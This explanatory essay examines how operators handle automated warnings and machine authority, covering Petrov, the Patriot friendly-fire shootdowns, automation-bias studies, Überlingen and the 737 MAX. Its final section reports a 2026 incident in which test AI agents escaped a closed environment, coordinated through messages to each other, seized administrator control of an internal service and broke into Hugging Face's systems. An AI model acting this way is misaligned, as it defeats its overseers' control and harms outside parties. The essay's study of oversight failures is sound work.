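In the popular version, Petrov kept the warning to himself and so prevented a nuclear war. The BBC reported that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate and that he broke his instructions by not passing the alert on. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond.

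Podvig disagrees. The computer probably sent the alarm automatically up the chain of command to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. At least three higher command centres could have judged the alarm themselves. Soviet plans at the time also did not call for a launch based on a warning alone. In Podvig's view, the leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

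Other false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data through the live computer to impress a visiting official, and command centres up to the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed it.

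Podvig concludes that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger of the 1983 alarm. He co-wrote the 2000 article that called it "all but disastrous", so his view seems to have changed as he learned more about Soviet procedures. He makes a strong case about how the system was supposed to work, but hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents are available, and nobody can know how frightened leaders would have behaved. Petrov himself was not reassured by how the system was supposed to work. He told the BBC he had been certain that nobody could correct any mistake he made.

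If Podvig is right, Petrov's personal judgement had little to do with why his decision was sound. The Soviet Union expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack, so it could doubt a warning and wait, whereas the Patriot crews had less than a minute to decide.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, which typically has three operators. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes two ways of running it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each object the radar tracks and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer carries out every step, and the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

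On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait descended rapidly towards a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew queried the object electronically, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both airmen in the Tornado died instantly.

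The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado met them. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. In conclusions that pilots copied into the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the board also criticised the rules for firing in self-defence because they did not prevent a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

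The electronic query uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically to a coded signal. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew thought it was working. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause and listed the IFF failure among the contributing factors.

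Petrov and the Patriot crew each checked a second source and got no answer. Petrov took this as a sign that there was no missile, but the Patriot crew took it as a sign that there was one. A missing answer is weaker evidence if the source often fails to answer anyway. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the version of IFF in use had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. A friendly aircraft could therefore easily fail to reply.

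### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped the Army investigate the shootdowns.

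Electromagnetic interference caused a radar to register a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted to be prepared to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

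The Defense Science Board's summary says that the system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the computer never classified the aircraft. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. If his account is right, a better way of telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved this pilot, because the mistake lay in the false track and the effect of the order.

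The standby arrangement was a crude interlock. Its one flaw was that, in automatic mode, readying a launcher and firing it were a single decision when they should have been two.

### What the crews could check, and when

The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than a minute to decide and was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Its operators were newly trained. The day before, the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile, which must have strengthened their confidence in it. The battery was also working alone because of a problem with its communications equipment, and it lacked the full picture of friendly air traffic that other units had.

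That isolation was not unusual. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and ships were too poor to give everyone a shared picture, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Even the connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

Waiting was the only check that would probably have worked. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was flying towards their radar, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

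In the F/A-18 case, the operators had one more chance to prevent the shootdown, because they could abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley regards this judgment as hindsight bias, since the director and the crews had done what the Army taught them.

Better information does not always help. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and an early expectation of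 attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The displays gave the altitude only as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The false warning came from the crew rather than the machine, and the captain had no independent way to notice the error in the few minutes he had.

### Hawley's argument about training

According to Hawley, a system whose crew is inadequately trained is in practice fully automated, whatever role the crew has on paper. An operator improves an automated decision only if he sometimes overrides the machine for good reasons. To do this with Patriot, he has to know what kinds of object the computer misidentifies and recognise such a case within seconds. An operator without that knowledge can only approve what the computer recommends, so the battery fires at the same targets as it would without him.

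The Tornado fits this argument well, because by the British account a crew did decide to fire. Hawley blames the Army for the crew's lack of independent judgement. After the first Gulf War in 1991, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Instructors drilled crews in fixed procedures and certified those who carried them out correctly. Hawley writes that such crews are "brittle" like the software, meaning that both fail in unusual situations. US policy required "positive human control" of these weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice a person at the controls could be enough to satisfy the policy.

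Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, which a member of the Army's investigating team later said had predicted everything that happened. This gives his explanation more weight than one devised afterwards, although it also gives him a stake in being right. The Defense Science Board independently reached a similar view. It found that the operating rules were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator involvement and control.

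Training has limits, because even an expert crew would have had under a minute, a silent IFF system and no view of the wider air traffic. Hawley partly concedes this. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably at all. This weakens his formula, because if no realistic amount of training is enough, the crew's training cannot determine whether the system is automatic in practice. He still accepts automatic operation when many missiles arrive at once, because a crew that distrusted the computer then would be overwhelmed.

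The Army added checks before a battery could fire, taught crews to question the computer's classifications and trained them on incidents like those of 2003. The Air Force began requiring batteries to get its permission before firing, and still required it when Hawley wrote. He considered the Army's changes incomplete because training was not much longer and crews in tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2026 the Army no longer used automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents.

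### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, and batteries engaged all nine. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

Even a classifier that seems very accurate can give mostly false warnings. Suppose it detects every real missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in a thousand for an attack. Over 41,000 sorties, it would give 41 false warnings and nine true ones, so only 18 percent of its warnings would be real. The error rate here is assumed, because the public reports do not give Patriot's actual rate. The next table shows how the result changes with other assumed rates.

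| Friendly sorties mistaken for an attack | False warnings | True warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 2 | 9 | 81% |

The last row resembles what happened, since Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. The match is loose because the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track, not a misclassified flight. Still, the row shows how good a system must be to do even that well. The real requirement was stricter, because one flight could pass several of the about 60 batteries in operation. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft.

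Many people ignore the base rate, which is the proportion of real threats among all the objects a system examines. When they hear that a classifier is right 99.9 percent of the time, they assume that 99.9 percent of its warnings are true. Petrov considered the base rate, at least informally, when he weighed the rarity of a surprise attack against the known faults of a new system. The British board made a related point when it said the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

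Firing at every warning can do less harm than never firing, even when most warnings are false. If 18 percent of warnings are real, a crew that always fires will destroy about 4.6 friendly aircraft for every missile it stops. That is still the less harmful policy if letting a missile through is more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders might have thought a missile was that much worse if they feared it carried a chemical warhead.

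An independent check offers a way out of this choice. Suppose IFF correctly identifies nine out of ten friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified. The 41 false warnings then fall to about four, and 69 percent of all remaining warnings are real. This result requires that the check fail for different reasons from the classifier and that it actually work nine times in ten. Safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended, would do a similar job without relying on equipment in the aircraft.

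### Experiments on following a machine that is wrong

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An operator makes an error of omission when he misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. He makes an error of commission when he follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite better evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simple simulated flight task, tracking a target while watching several gauges. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and what to do about it. The researchers told those with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

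On the few occasions when the aid failed to warn of a problem, students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. On a few others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it about 65 percent of the time even though the gauge in front of them was correct. The students were not professionals and nothing was at stake, but unlike the Patriot crews, they had a perfectly reliable second source and an explicit warning that the aid could be wrong.

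Robinette and colleagues (2016) simulated an emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. The researchers later filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

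In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Some may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger, or assumed that a robot marked as an emergency guide had information they lacked. Even so, the result suggests that seeing a machine fail once is not enough to make people doubt it in an emergency.

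### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

Recent trials have found similar effects among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

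Those figures may exaggerate the harm, because the cases with wrong suggestions could also have been harder. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by including cases without advice. The study gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Their diagnoses were 73 percent accurate without advice. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

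Warning people in advance does not seem to be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All received advice from a language model on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors, and this group scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest after statistical adjustment.

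None of these trials involved real patients, and all gave wrong advice far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might do less harm in total but be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen a hundred correct suggestions has little reason to examine the next one closely. Similarly, the crew that shot down the Tornado had seen their battery succeed the day before.

### When people stop answering alarms

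Operators who receive many false alarms may instead learn to doubt warnings. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly to a warning when fewer of the earlier warnings had been true. Like most operators, the participants had to break off another task to respond.

False alarms can also lead people not to respond at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. Those who did so in the 25 percent group responded to about a quarter of all their alarms.

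Matching helps only when operators have some other evidence of which alarms are true. In the Patriot illustration, a crew that answered 18 percent of its warnings at random would stop fewer than two of the nine missiles and still fire at about seven friendly aircraft.

Missed dangers and false alarms also affect trust differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had students track a target while an imperfect alarm monitored a second task for them. When the alarm tended to miss problems, the students watched the second task more closely themselves. When it tended to give false alarms, they responded to it less readily and relied on it less while it was silent. False alarms hurt their overall performance more than misses did. Making a detector sensitive enough to catch every danger can therefore cause its operators to overlook more of them.

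The effect does not appear everywhere. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Many had been watching the traffic themselves and had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it.

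## Überlingen and the Boeing 737 MAX: who has the final say

Airline pilots have their own collision alarm, which, unlike the controllers' alerts, gives instructions on how to manoeuvre. On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller told an airliner crew over southern Germany to descend, and just afterwards their alarm instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller and collided with a cargo jet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

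The Boeing 737 MAX posed the opposite problem. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew at Überlingen should have followed the machine, and regulators later gave its instruction priority over the controller's. The MAX pilots needed to stop the software. They already had final authority over their aircraft, but they could not use it to regain control.

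### One aircraft up, one down

The alarm is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. A computer in each aircraft sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates every second how soon they will be at their closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, says that at cruising height TCAS warns the crew of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the closest point. At about 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

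The two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. They choose the directions so that neither aircraft has to cross the other's altitude. At Überlingen, both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing 757 cargo jet was some 50 feet lower, so its crew received the instruction to descend and the crew of the Tupolev airliner received the instruction to climb.

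The designers allow pilots five seconds to react, which leaves about 30 seconds to manoeuvre. At the prescribed 1,500 feet a minute, one aircraft climbs about 750 feet in that time and the other descends as far, so they pass about 1,500 feet apart. Ignoring the advisory is much safer than doing the opposite. If one crew stays level, the aircraft still pass about 750 feet apart, but if that crew flies the wrong way at the same rate, they have no vertical separation.

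TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew goes the wrong way. To prevent too many changes, the designers allowed a reversal only after one aircraft had crossed the other's altitude and moved more than 100 feet beyond it. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended together, staying within 100 feet of each other's altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. A later version of the software can detect this situation and reverse the instruction to the crew that is complying.

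### The last minute

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic, which the crew has been watching | TCAS warns of traffic while the copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The climb advisory sounds as the pilot starts to descend | The descend advisory sounds, and the captain responds within about two seconds |
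| 33 | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

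Either instruction would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same plan. By impact the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU agrees that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls. He had some reason to trust the controller, because his crew had watched the other aircraft on the TCAS display for over a minute and the controller's instruction to descend seemed to settle how to respond. The crew had already begun to descend when the TCAS climb advisory sounded, and the controller then repeated his instruction. The investigators thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

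The captain may also not have known that the other crew would receive the opposite instruction. He and his colleagues had studied TCAS in a classroom and practised in a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator. The copilot seems to have understood the danger best, but he was sitting behind the pilots with no assigned duties on that flight, and he did not press his objection after the captain had decided.

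The controller then added to the confusion by telling the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The captain appears to have searched the wrong part of the sky. The controller also gave the Boeing's height as 36,000 feet, although it had already descended about 400 feet. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he could not see the descent until eight seconds before the collision.

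### Rules that allowed both answers

The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that it mattered only when no controller was available. But the guide's instructions were to follow a TCAS advisory even when it contradicted a controller.

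Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, was no clearer. One ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it was mainly a technical specification for equipment. The procedures for flight crews preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The BFU concluded that this freedom was incompatible with a system that relies on two crews making complementary manoeuvres. It accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but pointed out that he has no better basis for that decision than what TCAS can give him.

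A near-collision in Japan had already exposed the conflict. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant the other aircraft, a DC-10. TCAS instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, so both aircraft descended. They passed little more than 100 metres apart, and about 100 people on the 747 were hurt in the last-second manoeuvre. The Japanese investigators published their final report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision.

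In Japan the pilots saw each other's aircraft in daylight and could swerve. It was dark at Überlingen, and the pilots saw the other aircraft's lights but could not judge its height or path by eye until it was too late.

### What was missing in the control room

A centre in Zurich, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was controlling both aircraft. Two controllers were on duty for its entire airspace that night, and one had gone to rest in a lounge, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two adjacent screens with different scales and on two radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other, and the Boeing's report of its descent overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

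Technicians were reorganising the radar system and had switched it to a reduced mode. This removed a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nothing on his screen indicated that it was missing. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

The technicians had also asked to switch off the direct telephone lines to other control centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them, but gave in when the departing system manager asked again a few minutes later. A fault in the backup telephone system then kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen, and his repeated attempts distracted him from the other two aircraft. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a collision alert more than two minutes before the impact and phoned Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

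A second system manager, an extra controller and a member of management were in the room because of the technical work and could have helped, but nobody had told the controller what their roles were. He would have had to give his instruction a minute earlier to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

The BFU thought that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft safely, and that the reduced radar was good enough for safe operation. Neither the lone controller nor the reduced radar explains the accident by itself, but together with the failed telephones, they left nobody able to notice and correct the controller's oversight. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

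### The new rule and how often pilots follow it

After Überlingen, ICAO stated explicitly that a crew must follow an advisory even if a controller has given the opposite instruction. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, summarises the exception as a worse danger to the aircraft, such as hitting the ground or stalling. Controllers must not try to change the flight path of a crew that has reported an advisory.

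Pilots often fail to follow the rule correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined crews' responses using radar data covering nine million flight hours. They classified only 38 percent of advisories as followed. In 58 percent of cases, crews either ignored the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Responses had improved markedly 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still incorrect. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), puts the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34 percent.

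Pilots also responded poorly to plain instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 percent, and opposite reactions reached 22 percent. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, even though the analysts had allowed a generous margin.

In these figures, a pilot who responds slowly or too gently counts as failing to comply, even if he fully accepts the rule. The radar data cannot distinguish deliberate refusal from a clumsy response, and the study did not examine pilots' reasons, so the figures do not show that most pilots reject the machine's authority.

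How well pilots appear to comply also depends on the measure. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots complied fully in only 68 percent of the runs, but on average were in compliance for 96.6 percent of the time an advisory lasted. The figures differ because even a brief lapse keeps a run from counting as full compliance. Such a lapse still matters in the first few seconds, because it uses up time that the design depends on.

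Some crews still follow the controller instead of TCAS. In June 2011 two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a news report that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators found that a controller's clearance had put the aircraft in danger and that one crew had followed TCAS at first but then returned to the controller's instructions.

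A rule about advisories cannot help a crew that receives none. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that every day some aircraft flew over Europe with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports an average of 50 aircraft a day with the warnings-only setting.

Manufacturers have responded by automating the manoeuvre. According to 50SkyShades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly it without pilot action, partly because it feared crews would react too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. This may also improve compliance, if pilots take advisories more seriously when fewer seem unnecessary.

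The experimental evidence for automatic flying is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming found that it produced full compliance more often, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Their training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The results support practising the manoeuvre, but it would be premature to conclude from them that pilots should have no part in it.

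### What the 737 MAX pilots had been told

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which made the nose rise more easily when it was already high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

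MCAS activated based on the wing's angle of attack. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. In both cases MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

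Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and expected pilots to recognise a malfunction as a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. The remedy was to flip two switches that cut power to the tail's motor, then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the tail.

A fault in MCAS looked little like the one pilots had learned about. MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail for up to about nine seconds, then stopped. If a pilot corrected the movement with the electric switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the column, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed.

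Boeing had tested how pilots responded to MCAS in a simulator without those other warnings. The NTSB, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that the pilots' responses in the two accidents and on an earlier Lion Air flight "did not match the assumptions" behind Boeing's hazard assessment.

### What the crews did

On the day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and an extra pilot in the cockpit. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, they cut the power to the motor that adjusts the tail and reached their destination. Their written report mentioned the unreliable speed and height readings, but not the stall warning or that they had cut the power.

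The next crew therefore had little idea of what they were about to face. The captain kept the aircraft under control by countering MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switches. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each nose-down push. Nobody cut the power to the motor that moved the stabilizer on the tail, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

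The Ethiopian crew knew more, because after the first crash Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin repeating the procedure. The crew cut the power within a few minutes. By then the tail was badly out of position, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, apparently to use the electric switches, but MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

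Boeing had certified the aircraft for crews of two, and it had no good reason to assume that an average pair would diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a few seconds while several alarms sounded. Some critics have argued that better pilots would have survived, and this argument has some merit. The Ethiopian crew left the engines close to take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn, and the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did recover. But the Lion Air crew had a third pilot who was free to watch and think.

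Overriding MCAS was also less intuitive than pilots had reason to expect. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from driving the nose further down. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to counteract a pilot pulling back. The pilots still had the authority to override MCAS, but they now had to know which switches to use and use them before the forces became too great.

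### The Airbus and Boeing traditions

Airbus and Boeing have long set different limits on what a pilot can do. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as "hard". The pilot can move the controls freely, but the computers reject commands that could damage the aircraft or make it stall. Boeing's limits are "soft". The aircraft warns the pilot, who can still exceed the limits by persisting with the command. Under Boeing's stated principles, the pilot has final authority and automation is an aid.

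MCAS departed from Boeing's tradition because it worked against the pilot's natural action and because Boeing had not told pilots about it. It would also have broken the Airbus principle that automation must not take the aircraft out of its safe range. The accidents are therefore poor evidence that soft limits are more dangerous than hard ones.

Hard limits can fail in a similar way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position after take-off from Bilbao. Three sensors protect an aircraft only if they do not fail together. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the third and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. They removed the protection by switching off part of the air data system.

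Air France 447 shows the opposite weakness, since its hard limit stopped working when the computers lost reliable speed readings. In general, hard limits suit dangers that the aircraft can measure better than the pilot, while soft limits suit situations its designers did not foresee. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both traditions have good safety records when a manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots.

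### When a machine's instruction should prevail

A rule that always gives the machine the final say makes sense if the machine is more likely than the person to be right when they disagree. Suppose the machine gives the wrong instruction once in 1,000 cases and the person once in 50, and their mistakes are independent. In 100,000 cases, the machine will be wrong and the person right about 98 times, and the person will be wrong and the machine right about 1,998 times. The machine will therefore be right in about 95 percent of the disagreements.

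This calculation works only if the failure rate is known and the mistakes are independent. It also uses an average, which can mislead once something has broken. A sensor that fails on one flight in a million still makes the machine wrong for that whole flight. A pilot who sees that his two sets of instruments disagree should no longer rely on the average.

A crew that follows a false TCAS advisory usually makes a short, unnecessary climb or descent and then returns to its old height, whereas flying against a true one can cause a collision. The rule that crews follow TCAS over the controller could therefore be justified even if TCAS were wrong somewhat more often than controllers, provided that crews can still refuse when the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous.

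Permission to check the machine is of little use if checking takes longer than the danger allows. Two crews who stop to think may still both climb or both descend. The case for a fixed rule is weaker when there is more time, as there was for Petrov.

The following table applies these conditions to TCAS and to MCAS as Boeing first built it.

| Condition | TCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Better information than the person | Yes; it calculates the danger every second and coordinates with the other aircraft | No; it used one sensor, while the pilots could compare two sets of instruments |
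| Too little time for a person to decide | Yes; about 35 seconds, including the manoeuvre | Partly; a real stall needs a quick response, but a false one left time for a check between sensors |
| Independent checks | Partly; it works separately from air traffic control, but each aircraft has only one TCAS computer and relies on the other's reported height | No; it did not compare the two sensors |
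| Known failure rate | Partly; engineers had tested the logic in many simulated encounters | No; Boeing's estimate of the danger relied on an untested assumption about pilots |

TCAS meets the conditions imperfectly, but well enough to justify the rule. An aircraft that reports the wrong height can mislead both computers, and the BFU noted that airlines could fly for up to ten days with TCAS out of order. Poor compliance weakens the protection, but if anything it strengthens the case for the rule, because each crew has to predict what the other will do.

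MCAS failed most of the conditions, so it should not have been able to override a pilot who was resisting it. Before the US regulator allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and shut MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail too far for a pilot to hold the nose up by pulling back. The regulator also required pilots to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator.

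## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: warning signs that were not acted on

Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than six weeks to act between the first trouble they noticed and the break-in, while the crews at Überlingen and on the 737 MAX had seconds or minutes.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in a series of steps. Without being told to, hundreds of these agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

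The operators in this case were the researchers who ran the tests and the security staff who responded to alarms. Almost everything the public knows about their decisions comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August. The main outside source, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day and examined the agents' actions but not the staff's. One of its three investigators came from Redwood Research, which, like METR, studies the risks of advanced AI.

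### Six weeks of signs

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet from a closed environment and left each other messages on an internal software service | An internal team noticed signs of both |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test need not stop |
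| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic made the software service fail | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service; they took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI had just resumed the tests, and staff did not detect the new access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect it |
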